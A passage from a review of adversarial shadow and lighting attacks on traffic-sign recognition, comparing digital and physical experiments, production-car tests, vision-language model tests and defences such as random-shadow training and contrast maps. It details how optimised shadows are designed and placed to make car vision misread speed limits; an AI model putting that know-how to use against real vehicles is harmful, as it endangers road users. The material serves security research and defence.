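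The answer affects the paper's finding about attention. If the program used the printed formula, the search with λ = 0 was selecting the less harmful shadows, and the attention term was the main part of the score that favored more harmful ones. The gain of 11 to 18 percentage points would then be weak evidence that disturbing attention helps a working attack. The code, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues released as ShadowSeq, should show which sign they used in the formula.

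They also report that the attention term makes shadows less conspicuous. On one 50 km/h sign, the shadow found with the term left most of the digit 5 visible. Their measure of the difference between clean and shadowed pictures averaged 0.165 with the term. They write that it was significantly higher without the term, but give no figure.

### Shadows as a trial defence for private images

In one experiment, the owner of the picture adds the shadow. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) studies how someone might spy on images while a neural network processes them. The network runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and the spy has a circuit on the same chip. Commercial clouds still give each FPGA to one customer at a time, but researchers are developing ways to share them.

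The spy's circuit senses small changes in voltage, which depend partly on each pixel value's Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its binary form. From these measurements, the spy reconstructs a rough picture and runs it through a classifier to find out what it shows.

Etim and colleagues tried several defences, one of which was to add adversarial shadows to pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They placed the shadows with particle swarm optimisation. Because the photographs have no sign to outline, the researchers used the whole image as the mask. The search is slow, so they suggest preparing a set of shadows in advance and applying one at random.

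Etim and colleagues tested the shadows on two images against seven versions of the spy's classifier, which had five designs. Three of the seven recognised the first image without a shadow, and two recognised it with one. Three recognised the second image with its shadow, but there is no result without the shadow for comparison. They write that the shadow sometimes failed or even helped the spy, perhaps because its edges add contrast that makes the Hamming weights easier to tell apart.

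Darkening a pixel also does not reliably change its Hamming weight. With k = 0.43, a grey value of 200 (11001000 in binary) becomes about 81 (01010001). Both contain three 1s, so the spy would measure the same weight.

The defence also harms the owner's own network, which must still classify the shadowed picture, because the search chooses shadows that cause errors. Etim and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy only for their main defence, which replaces each pixel value with another of different weight. Its mildest version cut the accuracy of one of the owner's networks from 72.4% to 28.5% on 50,000 images, but reduced the accuracy of a spy's classifier of the same design only from 63.6% to 60.6%.

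The trial is weak evidence that shadows work as a defence, but it shows a use for them that doesn't require a real shadow. The picture doesn't have to look as if it came from a real scene, and the owner already has the right to edit it.

### What a digital copy requires

An attacker who edits the image doesn't need sunshine, a place to put a board that casts the shadow, or a prediction of how the camera will record it, and the shadow doesn't move with the sun. They can also fit a new shadow to each image and, with access to the model's scores, test it before using it.

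However, the attacker must be able to change the image to add a digital shadow. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of threats to self-driving systems, also covers attacks that exploit hardware weaknesses. An electromagnetic attack of this kind can disturb the signal between the camera and the processor without touching the sign or editing a file. But it adds coloured strips to the picture, while a shadow attack requires control over where a triangle's three corners fall and how dark it is inside.

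Attackers may find it easier to access the images a classifier receives when the classifier is not in a car. Anyone who submits their own photographs to an online classifier can add a shadow before uploading them. A shadow painted into a Street View picture has no effect on a car on the road, because the car's camera takes its own picture of the sign.

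## Physical experiments: real shadows filmed by a real camera

A shadow has to fall on the sign itself to affect the picture a car's camera takes. Zhong and colleagues filmed such shadows in five videos totaling 620 frames, one in sunlight and four in a dark stairwell lit by a flashlight. The classifier misread at least 95% of the frames in each video. These videos appear to be the only direct evidence, since no other team seems to have published a test of adversarial shadows cast on real traffic signs.

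### Preparing a shadow for a real sign

Zhong and colleagues first cast a random test shadow on the sign and used it to measure k. For example, if the white background has a lightness of 88 in the light and 37 in the shade, k is 37/88, or about 0.42.

Measuring k on site avoids modelling the light, the sign's surface and the camera separately, but it gives only one number for the whole sign. Zhong and colleagues did not publish their measured values, so readers cannot tell how dark the shadows in the five videos were.

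They then used expectation over transformation (EOT) to search for a triangle on an image of the sign. This search accepts any wrong label, which can leave the classifier's errors inconsistent. Suppose one triangle makes the classifier label a 25 mph sign as 35 in six of the eleven images that EOT scores and as "signal ahead" in the other five, while another triangle produces 35 in all eleven. If both lower the average confidence in "25" equally, the search ranks them equally.

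Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a second search, which they call prediction stabilisation. It takes the wrong label w that the first search produced and looks for the triangle corners V that

maximise E[f_w(h(S(x, P, M, k)))] over V, on condition that the top label is w.

Here f_w is the classifier's confidence in w, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the EOT formula for shadows. The second search would choose the triangle that produces 35 every time.

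This resembles a targeted attack, but the attacker doesn't choose the target. If the first search produces a harmless label, the second makes the classifier repeat it. Zhong and colleagues filmed no shadows designed without the second search, so its contribution is unknown.

### The five videos

Outdoors, they used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow on a US 25 mph sign and filmed it with a camera moving towards the sign. Indoors, they placed four US speed limit signs on the landing between two floors. A flashlight fixed on the upper floor supplied the light, and someone filmed each sign while walking up from the lower floor.

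| Light | True sign | Commonest wrong label | Frames misread | Frames given that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, 220 frames | 25 mph | 35 mph | 100% | 95.91% |
| Flashlight, 100 frames | 25 mph | 35 mph | 100% | 88% |
| Flashlight, 100 frames | 30 mph | 35 mph | 100% | 93% |
| Flashlight, 100 frames | 35 mph | 30 mph | 95% | 71% |
| Flashlight, 100 frames | 45 mph | Signal ahead | 100% | 76% |

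The classifier labeled 211 of the 220 outdoor frames (95.9%) as 35 mph and gave the other nine another wrong label. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues produced their intended label in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a car. That attack was targeted and used a different sign, but the outdoor shadow produced its most common wrong label at least as consistently.

The indoor results varied more. On the 35 mph sign, the classifier read 5 frames correctly, 71 as 30 mph, and 24 as something else. In the published frames of the 45 mph sign, the label alternates between "signal ahead" and "pedestrian crossing", so the second search did not fully stabilize the label.

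The consequences of these errors would also differ. Reading 25 as 35 would let a car go too fast, reading 35 as 30 would only slow it down, and reading 45 as "signal ahead" would replace the speed limit with a warning.

### Why a steady wrong label defeats voting

A majority vote over many frames cancels scattered errors but fails if most frames share the same error. In four of the five videos, the correct label got no votes, so any vote would have produced a wrong answer. In the video of the 35 mph sign, the correct label got five votes out of 100, against 71 for 30 mph, so a vote over the whole video would also fail. A vote over a few consecutive frames might briefly succeed if the five correct frames were close together, but Zhong and colleagues do not report where in the video they occurred.

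The share of frames with the same wrong label matters more in a stricter system. A car that accepts a label only if at least 80% of the frames agree would display a false 35 mph limit in three of the videos, including the outdoor one. For the 35 and 45 mph signs indoors, no label reaches 80%, so the car would display neither the true limit nor a false one.

Zhong and colleagues inferred from the steady labels that voting would be ineffective, but they did not run a voting algorithm. Their inference is reasonable for these videos. Production cars may combine frames differently, and tests on cars are needed to show what drivers would see.

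### Weaknesses of the design

The tests covered only four kinds of sign, all US speed limits with black digits on white. For three of the four, the most common wrong label was another speed limit, and those signs differ mainly in their digits. A stop sign differs from other signs in shape, colour and text, so success on speed limit signs is weak evidence of how easily a real shadow would fool a classifier on a stop sign. Zhong and colleagues do not explain how they chose the signs or report whether they tried others.

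The outdoor video shows a single approach, which nobody repeated from another lane, on another day or with another camera. The paper omits the frame rate, distances and light level, so the test is hard to repeat exactly. At 30 frames a second, the video would last about seven seconds. If the camera moved at walking pace, it covered about 10 metres in that time, whereas a car at 50 km/h would cover about 100.

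A different camera path can change the result considerably. Zimmer and colleagues projected ten infrared patterns onto signs and tested them with the camera at various positions. All ten produced the intended false speed limit when the camera was 5 metres back from the sign and 2 metres to the side, but only five did when it was half a metre further to the side.

The hand-drawn boxes in the outdoor trial guaranteed the classifier a well-framed sign. A detector might have drawn the boxes less accurately or missed the sign in some frames. It's hard to predict which way this would change the result, because missing a sign is also a failure for the car, though a different one from reading 25 as 35.

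Zhong and colleagues also report no video of the same signs without a shadow. LISA-CNN would probably have read the outdoor sign well without the shadow, given its accuracy on clean test images, but the new camera, the distances and the individual sign could each have caused some errors. The missing comparison matters more indoors, because images with dark signs had been removed from the datasets, and a sign lit by a flashlight in a dark stairwell may look unlike the images that remained.

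They also don't report results for a randomly placed shadow, so it is unclear in the videos, as in the digital tests, how much the search contributed. Related digital experiments suggest that chance can account for a large part of an attack's success. Zimmer and colleagues placed simulated infrared patterns at random on GTSRB pictures in dim light. On average, 45.4% of the pictures fooled the classifier on the first try, compared with 90.6% after an optimised search. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who study reflected light, compared their particle swarm with a random search on everyday photographs. With triangles of white light, the random search succeeded on 81.5% of the photographs and the swarm on 95.13%. Both experiments used added light, so the proportions could be quite different for shadows.

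### Why the two headline rates do not give the gap

Zhong and colleagues' digital attack succeeded on 98.23% of LISA images, and their outdoor shadow produced one wrong label in 95.91% of frames. These percentages measure different things, so the difference of 2.3 percentage points is not a measure of the gap between digital and physical attacks.

The digital rate includes any wrong label, while the video's 95.91% includes only readings of 35 mph. If any wrong label counts, the rates are 98.23% for edited images and 100% for the video, so the real shadow seems to work better than the simulated one.

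Even that comparison is unsound, because the digital test covered several hundred images from 16 classes, each with its own triangle, while the video shows one triangle on one sign. That triangle also came from a more demanding search. The digital rate of 98.23% applies to k = 0.43. If the outdoor shadow had a k of 0.60, the digital rate to compare would be 88.81%.

To compare painted and cast shadows properly, a researcher could film the same approach with and without the cast shadow, paint the same triangle into the clean frames, and compare the classifier's labels in frames matched by distance. If both shadows caused errors in 80 of 100 matched frames, only the painted one in 15, only the cast one in two, and neither in three, the success rates would be 95% for the painted shadow and 82% for the cast one, a gap of 13 points. The 17 frames in which only one shadow caused an error would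 show where the simulation went wrong. Yuan and Zhang made a similar comparison for printed patches, but nobody seems to have done so for shadows.

### Other light on real signs

Three teams that attack signs with added light also report both digital and physical results.

Hsiao and colleagues worked with four signs in use on their university campus. They recorded a 20-second video of light falling on each sign and used it to adjust their light simulator to that scene. This is a more thorough version of measuring k, because the adjustment accounts for how each part of the sign responds to light. They then searched for a spot of light that would cause an error and recreated it with a round mirror in daytime and a flashlight at night.

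The classifier misidentified all four signs under both kinds of light. It labeled a general caution sign as a right-of-way sign with 62% confidence in daytime and 99% at night. Four signs is a very small sample, and the results come from individual photographs, so they do not show whether the errors would last as a car approached.

Wang, Yao and colleagues reflected sunlight or a flashlight beam off a mirror through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out. They show four photographs of stop signs that the classifier misclassified, twice as "road work", once as "yield" and once as a 30 km/h limit, but they give no success rate for real signs. The success rates they report for physical tests, 81.25% and 87.5%, come from printed photographs of everyday objects. They lit six printouts in eight colours each, which gave 48 photographs per light source. A reader could easily mistake these rates for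 results on traffic signs, because the paper also reports digital results for stop signs.

Zimmer and colleagues projected their patterns with an infrared lamp and a printed transparent film. They checked that the classifier still read the sign correctly when the lamp lit it without a pattern, a control the shadow trials lacked. They also tried a second camera, and nine of ten patterns still worked.

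The table counts any wrong label as a success. The digital rates for Hsiao and colleagues are for 120 queries per image.

| Study and light | Edited images misread | Physical test | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, shadow in sunlight | 98.23% on LISA (k = 0.43) | One sign, 220 frames | 100% of frames |
| Zhong and colleagues, shadow by flashlight | As above | Four signs, 400 frames | 98.75% of frames |
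| Hsiao and colleagues, mirror by day | 82.2% on LISA, 65.1% on GTSRB | Four campus signs | 4 of 4 signs |
| Hsiao and colleagues, flashlight at night | 87.3% on LISA, 94.2% on GTSRB | The same four signs | 4 of 4 signs |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues, coloured light on stop signs | 68.5% to 97.5% on LISA-CNN, depending on shape; 100% on GTSRB-CNN | Example photographs | No rate reported |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues, coloured light on everyday pictures | 99.3% (rectangles, ResNet-50) | Six printouts, 48 photographs per light source | 81.25% in sunlight, 87.5% by flashlight |
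| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared at 1,000 lux | 94.88% on GTSRB | Ten patterns outdoors, camera standing still | 10 of 10 patterns |
| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared filmed from a moving car | As above | Video at 10 and 30 km/h | 84.8% and 84.4% of frames |

In most rows with both rates, the physical rate is higher. This does not show that real light makes the attacks stronger, because the digital tests covered hundreds of images, including difficult ones, while the physical tests covered a few selected signs and used more carefully prepared attacks. For their physical patterns, Zimmer and colleagues used larger images, allowed up to 2,500 queries and applied EOT.

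The attack succeeded less often when Zimmer and colleagues filmed from a moving car. Each run started 30 metres from the sign, so the video included small, distant views as well as close ones. They attribute some of the variation between runs to slight differences in the driving path and to the tests taking several hours. They ran their own classifier on the recorded video, so the tests do not show how a production car would react.

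The light level also limits what we can learn about shadows from these studies. Zimmer and colleagues measured about 1,000 lux on the sign outdoors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports about 7,000 lux for its cloudy tests and 18,000 for its sunny ones. Stronger daylight makes the infrared pattern harder to detect. In Zimmer and colleagues' digital tests on GTSRB, the success rate fell from 94.88% at 1,000 lux to 28.56% at 5,000. A shadow attack, by contrast, needs strong direct sunlight.

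Reflected sunlight can be used for attacks by day, but it changes a sunlit sign less than a shadow does. A flat mirror can at most roughly double the direct light on a sign that already faces the sun, which might raise the lightness of a white area from 68 to 90. A shadow with k = 0.43 lowers the lightness of a white area from 90 to 39. A successful mirror attack is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform with a shadow on the same sign.

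*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), the newest infrared study, puts a rotating bar of infrared lights in front of two different signs. The bar appears as a patterned disc if the camera's exposure lasts at least one full turn. This requirement restricts the attack to dawn or night for typical cameras. The study tests a wider range of models, 12 in total, at distances of up to 20 metres and reports high success rates. The shadow videos provide no comparable evidence that one cast shadow can fool several models.

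### Lighting attacks on vision-language models

Sign classifiers choose from a fixed list of signs, while vision-language models connect images with text and can handle a much wider range of tasks. For example, CLIP scores how well descriptions fit a picture, and LLaVA captions pictures and answers questions about them. Developers have begun to use such models in automated driving, so it matters whether light and shadow can mislead them too.

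Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with triangles of coloured light in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*. A genetic algorithm chose each triangle's position, size, shape and colour. They ran this attack and, for comparison, the shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues on the same 300 photographs of everyday scenes. The table shows the share of photographs that each of four versions of CLIP labelled correctly.

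| Model | Unaltered | Simulated shadow | Simulated coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 11% |

Shadows were much less effective here than on sign classifiers. They lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 percentage points, compared with 62 to 82 for coloured light. Zhao and colleagues then tested six question-answering models on pictures altered to fool CLIP-type models. Shadows did not change the share of correct answers for two of the models and lowered it by 1 to 13 points for the other four. Coloured light lowered it by 38 to 57 points.

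The larger models may be more robust to shadows, but the task is also easier. A bear with a shadow across it still has the shape and fur of a bear, while a speed limit depends on one or two digits. The darkness and size of the shadows could also explain part of the difference, but Zhao and colleagues do not report either. Testing the same models on shaded traffic signs would be more informative.

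For the physical tests, the researchers shone a flashlight through coloured plastic and a triangular cut-out onto everyday objects. They filmed each object for about five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod, with and without the light. The light caused errors in the models' labels, captions and answers. For example, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink.

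The physical results ranked the models differently from the digital ones. OpenAI CLIP lost the most accuracy on edited images and EVA-CLIP the least. On video, under the light, EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP misclassified a larger share of frames than OpenAI CLIP did. The published shares are for individual examples, so the reversal could be due to which objects were filmed. The reversal is still a reason not to choose the safest model from digital results alone.

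Zhao and colleagues used only added light in their filmed experiments. They tested shadows only digitally, and none of the objects they describe is a traffic sign.

### The search for a repetition

Other researchers have reused the shadow attack several times, but always on image files. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) used Street View pictures, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues used GTSRB sequences. Zhong and colleagues released their code, so the effort of working with real signs and sunlight is probably why no one has repeated the physical experiments.

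Repeating the experiment on more signs would be far more informative than filming the same signs for longer. If a cast shadow fooled the classifier on 20 out of 20 randomly chosen signs, researchers could be 95% confident that the attack works on at least 86% of similar signs. They could not make such an estimate from a single sign, even with a thousand misread frames.

It could also test whether people notice the shadow, which Zhong and colleagues assumed they would not. Zimmer and colleagues describe attacks that imitate shadows, snow or stickers as often easy to spot because the patterns look unnatural, but they did not test this either.

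The closest later experiment, in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), used real sunlight that passed through openings in a canopy and left bright strips inside its shadow on a road. Lane detectors, software that finds lanes in camera images, can mistake these strips for painted lane markings. A genetic algorithm chose the length, width, position and angle of the strips using three lane detectors. The tests included a scale model of a road and an outdoor trial in which a car with an add-on driver-assistance device left its lane.

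In a separate test under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the strips. This somewhat supports the idea that drivers overlook unusual patterns of light and shade, but a strip on the road is different from a dark triangle across a sign the driver is trying to read.

The lane attack is also easier to explain, because a bright strip on the road looks like a lane marking and a person might make the same mistake at a glance. A triangular shadow on a 25 mph sign looks nothing like the number 35. The outdoor lane trial therefore confirms that planned patterns of real sunlight can mislead a camera system, but it doesn't replicate the finding about signs.

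## Vehicle tests: from a misread frame to a mistaken car

No researchers appear to have driven a production car past a real sign with an adversarial shadow on it. The main study of production cars, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, tested stickers. Its results matter for shadows because any attack on a sign also has to fool the software that combines the labels from many frames and decides what the car displays.

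### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues took three published attacks and designed each with two surrogate models, networks used in place of the cars' closed software. They tested the results on four car models and two types of sign, stop signs and speed limits. Of the 30 combinations they tried, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, or two in 30, so the other two worked every time. In the original papers, the attacks had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average.

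The two averages measure different things, so the drop has no single explanation. The original papers mostly counted images or frames that a research model misread, while the car tests counted what the car recognised. A sticker could fail on a car because the car's network differs from the surrogate, or because its software discards occasional wrong readings. Neither problem applied to the filmed shadows of Zhong and colleagues, because the classifier that guided their search also labelled each video frame separately.

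The results were also uneven across models, which the average doesn't show. An attack that always works on one model and never on the others has a low average success rate, but owners of that model are fully exposed. An attacker who could test several models in advance would pick the vulnerable one.

### A memory tied to a place

Wang, Xie and colleagues think one likely reason for the low success rate is spatial memorisation, in which a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. This is useful in normal driving because a lorry may block a sign, and a roadside sign leaves the camera's view shortly before the car reaches it.

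Three of the four cars had this memory. It lasted at least a minute after the sign was hidden, so it does not expire on a short timer.

This is a serious obstacle for an attack meant to hide a sign. Suppose a car has five chances to detect and store the sign as it approaches, and the attack blocks each one with probability p. The attack must block all five to keep the sign out of memory, which happens with probability p⁵ if the chances are independent. With p = 0.9, p⁵ ≈ 0.59, so an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign on only about 59% of drives.

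An attack meant to make a false sign appear needs to succeed in only one of the five frames. If it succeeds in each frame independently with probability p, its overall probability of success is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or 0.99999 for p = 0.9. To succeed on 90% of drives, it needs a p of only about 0.37, while an attack meant to hide a sign needs about 0.98 because it must succeed in all five frames.

### Which case does a shadow resemble?

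A shadow that turns a 25 mph limit into a 35 both hides the real limit and supplies a false one, so the result depends on the car's rule for handling conflicting readings of the same sign. Manufacturers don't publish these rules. The table shows four possible rules for a car that reads the sign five times, with a 90% chance of reading 35 and a 10% chance of reading 25 each time.

| Rule for conflicting readings | Chance of displaying 35, independent moments | Chance of displaying 35, all five moments alike |
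|---|---|---|
| Any reading of 25 wins | 59% | 90% |
| The latest reading wins | 90% | 90% |
| The most frequent reading wins | 99% | 90% |
| Any reading of 35 wins | 99.999% | 90% |

The last column is for a shadow that either works at all five moments of a drive or fails at all five. The moments are then no longer independent, and the rule makes no difference.

A fixed shadow is probably closer to this second case. The triangle, sign, sun and camera stay the same throughout the approach, so if thin cloud has made the shadow too pale, or if the shadow has drifted a few centimetres since the search, it weakens the attack in every frame. The outdoor shadow produced the same wrong label in nearly every frame, and most of the painted triangles that fooled the classifier for more than half of a sequence did so for almost all of it. Memory may therefore protect a car less against a well-placed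 shadow than the 59% figure suggests.

The errors could also depend on distance. A shadow might work while the sign is small in the image but fail in the last 15 metres, once the digits are sharp. A car that uses the latest reading would display the correct limit, while one that prioritizes the first confident reading would display the wrong one. A shadow study would need to report the label at each distance as well as the share of wrong frames.

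### False signs on real cars

Attacks on production sign readers predate the shadow attack. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues printed altered speed limit signs and drove a car past them on a test track in the Negev desert. People could still read the original number on each sign, and the grey blotches could pass for wear, but the signs were designed to make the car's sign reader detect a different limit.

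The researchers knew nothing about the car's software and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool it. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. They ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. About 100 candidates fooled the classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean sign correctly, and the researchers chose a final set from these by hand.

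Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. All the printed signs had already passed a demanding selection, so this rate is a poor guide to how often an untested design would work. The successful signs worked on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 km/h and as the light changed over several hours. This is further evidence that errors caused by a fixed alteration are not independent.

Morgulis and colleagues also counted it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. They counted it as a failure when the car showed no reaction, although a driver who relies on the display would then miss the limit. In a shadow trial that used the same definition, a shadow that merely hid the sign would count as a failure.

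*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) used light instead of print. A drone projected a traffic sign, and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera, reported it as real. This appearing attack used added light to create a sign, so it did not have to suppress the correct reading of an existing one.

The strongest results on recent cars also come from appearing attacks. The printed posters in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* made two production cars display a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs. The researchers drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The 97% therefore probably means one failure in 30 or 40 drives.

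The gap between 97% and 6.67% is consistent with the calculated effect of memory, but the two studies also used different cars, and the posters came from a newer method that transferred well between research models. At night, a research model took the poster for a stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. The poster study argues that a car with spatial memorisation could still be fooled every time, but it did not test this on a car. With five independent moments at 47.8%, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%. It could be lower if the errors cluster at short range.

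A sign stored in the car's memory on one drive can affect the next, which complicates testing. Following the advice of Wang, Xie and colleagues, the researchers in the poster study moved the car away after each run and checked that its memory was clear. This procedure would be awkward with a shadow, because the shadow moves with the sun. If ten drives took half an hour and the board stood one metre in front of a sign that faced the sun, the shadow would move about 13 cm during the test. Researchers would have to reposition the board between drives or include the shadow's movement in what they measure.

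### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

In many cars, misreading a speed limit sign only changes a symbol on the dashboard. If the car acts on what its cameras detect, an attack must also start early enough and last long enough to change how the car drives.

The poster study tested its poster in a driving simulator, with ten runs from random starting positions. The poster made the simulated car stop for a non-existent stop sign in all ten runs, while none of the older attacks tested did, mainly because the new poster worked from farther away. In a separate comparison on outdoor video, the new poster worked from 30 metres, while one of the older posters worked only from about 15 metres, which a car covers in 1.1 seconds at 50 km/h. An attack that fakes a speed limit needs less range than one that fakes a stop sign, because the car can still respond after passing the sign.

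A car doesn't always react to a misreading at long range either. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians walking close together carried a pattern meant to make a car detect a stop sign. In several tests the model often detected one, but the vehicle did not stop, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system.

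Their own experiments used small research vehicles that follow a track by camera. They published measurements for one, the Yahboom X3, at speeds of 1 to 2 metres a second. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The table shows the average change in the steering command, on the vehicle's own scale, and the effect on frames processed per second.

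| Attack | Where it enters | Steering deviation | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False steering target | After the model | 0.72 | Changed by 0.3% |
| Optimised pixel changes (iterative) | Image, before the model | 0.42 | Fell by 68.5% |
| Projected false lane lines | Scene, before the camera | 0.27 | Changed by 4.0% |
| Dropped frames | Between camera and model | Under 0.1 | Fell by 74.8% |

The experiment compares digital and physical attacks on the same vehicle. The pixel changes moved the steering more than the projected lines did, but they required the attacker to already control the vehicle's software. Calculating them on board also raised the processing time per frame by 3,360%, so the vehicle processed far fewer frames. Dropping frames alone hardly affected the steering, which suggests that most of the 0.42 came from the altered pixels. The projected lines needed no access to the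 software and used none of the vehicle's computing time, and a cast shadow would share both advantages.

None of these trials involved signs or shadows. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the artificial lighting constant to within 5%, whereas outdoor shadows depend on light that changes from minute to minute.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a more complete takeover. Its attack displayed optimised patches on a phone screen in view of a physical test vehicle, and changing the patch changed the vehicle's steering direction. In normal driving, the steering angle averaged 1.4 degrees in one environment and 0.3 in the other, both close to straight. Under attack, the vehicle completed the full planned sequence of turns in both environments, which the paper reports as 100% success. An attacker can change the pattern on a screen as needed, unlike the single shadow cast by a board, which moves only with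 the sun.

The closest vehicle test to a shadow on a sign is still the lane experiment in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, which used bright strips of sunlight inside a canopy's shadow. The car was a 2022 Honda Civic steered by a Comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the open-source driving software Openpilot. At 10 o'clock on a winter morning, in a closed area, the system mistook the two strips for lane lines and steered the car into cardboard barriers. The real lines were only 1.6 metres apart, about half the width of an ordinary lane, which may have made the system more likely to follow the strips instead.

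In the simulations before that drive, a misreading did not always cause a driving error. A single strip fooled the lane detector, but the simulated car kept to its path because the software fell back on the kerb or the original markings. The car left the lane only when a parallel strip created a complete false lane. A speed limit sign offers less of this protection, since one wrong number is a complete instruction and there may be nothing else in the picture to contradict it.

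### What maps, tracking and drivers could add

A map could contradict a misread sign. According to the lane study, cars with higher levels of automation use detailed maps that include speed limits, which should make driving errors less likely. If the map lists a limit of 25 and the camera reads 35, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the camera's reading. Roadworks and recent changes weaken this check, because the sign may then be right and the map out of date. A car that always followed the map would hardly need to read signs. A shadow's effect would depend heavily on how production cars resolve such conflicts, and the sticker tests do not show this for shadows.

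Tracking compares each new frame with the ones before it. In the lane study, a Kalman filter, which predicts where the lane lines should be next and gives less weight to readings that don't fit, prevented the software from accepting the false lane in 58.5% to 68.0% of cases. Tracking would probably help less with signs. The software was already following the road's true lines when the strips appeared, so the strips conflicted with earlier frames. A car that approaches a shaded sign may never have read it correctly, and if its first readings are all 35, tracking reinforces the error.

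The remaining safeguard is the driver, who in most current cars must watch the road and correct the system. But people were poor at noticing the strips of light. In the lane study, participants watched simulated drives and were asked to report anything abnormal. In clear weather, they reported a problem in 20% of the trials with strips and 14% of those without, a small difference for people who had been told to look out for problems.

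To catch the car's error, a driver only needs to read the number on the shaded sign and notice that the dashboard shows a different one. They don't need to recognise the shadow as an attack. But a driver who missed the sign and checks the dashboard for the limit would see only the wrong limit.

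## Defence experiments: what helps and whether it was tested on real shadows

No team appears to have tested a defence against a shadow cast on a real sign. Published tests of defences against shadows used edited images, and the few physical trials of defences used printed patterns or infrared light. Some tests used an adaptive attacker, who searches for a new shadow once the defence is in place. Others reused shadows designed for an undefended network, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

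### Training with random shadows

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training. In each pass through the training set, called an epoch, software attacks every image and trains the network to label the altered version correctly. Zhong and colleagues found this too slow for shadows because every image needs its own search. GTSRB has about 39,000 training images, and a successful search against GTSRB-CNN took 127 queries on average, so one epoch would need about five million queries.

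They instead darkened one random triangle on each image, with a random k, and retrained both networks. They then reran the full search on the retrained networks so the attacker could adapt. The table gives their results at k = 0.43.

| Network | Signs that resist the attack | Accuracy on clean images | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, original | 1.73% | 99.63% | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, retrained | 40.93% | 99.56% | 850 |
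| GTSRB-CNN, original | 9.53% | 99.00% | 127 |
| GTSRB-CNN, retrained | 25.57% | 98.91% | 465 |

The training barely lowers clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeds on 59% of the LISA signs and 74% of the GTSRB signs. The extra queries are a weak obstacle because an attacker with a copy of the network can classify 850 small pictures in seconds. Queries would be a bigger obstacle if each one required a new piece of cardboard and a new photograph.

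Random shadows are weaker training than optimised ones because they teach the network to do well on average, while the attacker needs only one triangle that works. If θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and the loss measures its error, the two kinds of training aim to

minimise over θ the average of loss(θ, S(x, P, M, k)) over random triangles and values of k (random shadows)

minimise over θ the maximum of loss(θ, S(x, P, M, k)) over all triangles (optimised shadows)

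where both are also averaged over the training images. Suppose one triangle in 200 fools the network on a particular image. In 100 epochs, random drawing produces such a triangle at least once with a probability of only 39%. An attacker who tries 500 random triangles finds one with a probability of 92%. A cheap compromise would be to draw ten triangles per image and train on the most harmful one.

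The training shadows came from the same formula as the attack, with a sharp edge, one value of k and no blue tint. The retrained networks may therefore have learned to cope with the formula's shadows but not with real ones. Zhong and colleagues had already filmed 620 frames of real shadows. They could have run the retrained LISA-CNN on those frames as a first physical test, though an easy one, since they had designed those shadows to fool the original network.

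### Adding a map of local contrast

Wang, Mayor and colleagues give the network a fourth input channel besides red, green and blue. This channel contains a black and white map of the picture's local contrast, which a shadow changes much less than it changes brightness.

One version, called adaptive thresholding, compares each pixel s(i, j) with T(i, j), a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it. The map is white where s(i, j) > T(i, j) and black elsewhere. If shade multiplies every pixel in the block by the same factor c, the comparison becomes c·s(i, j) > c·T(i, j), which gives the same result.

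The simulated shadow does not multiply all pixel values by exactly the same factor, but pixels usually keep their colours in the map. Suppose white pixels with a value of 200 border a black digit with a value of 40, and the three columns of the block have weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. The average is 160 around the last white pixel and 80 around the first black one. The white pixel is above its average and the black one is below, so the map shows them as white and black. With k = 0.43, the pixel values fall to about 81 and 21 and the averages to about 66 and 36, so both pixels keep their colours.

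The shadow's edge still appears on the map as a thin line, because it is also a local contrast. The line is the same for a pale shadow as for a dark one, since the map has only two values.

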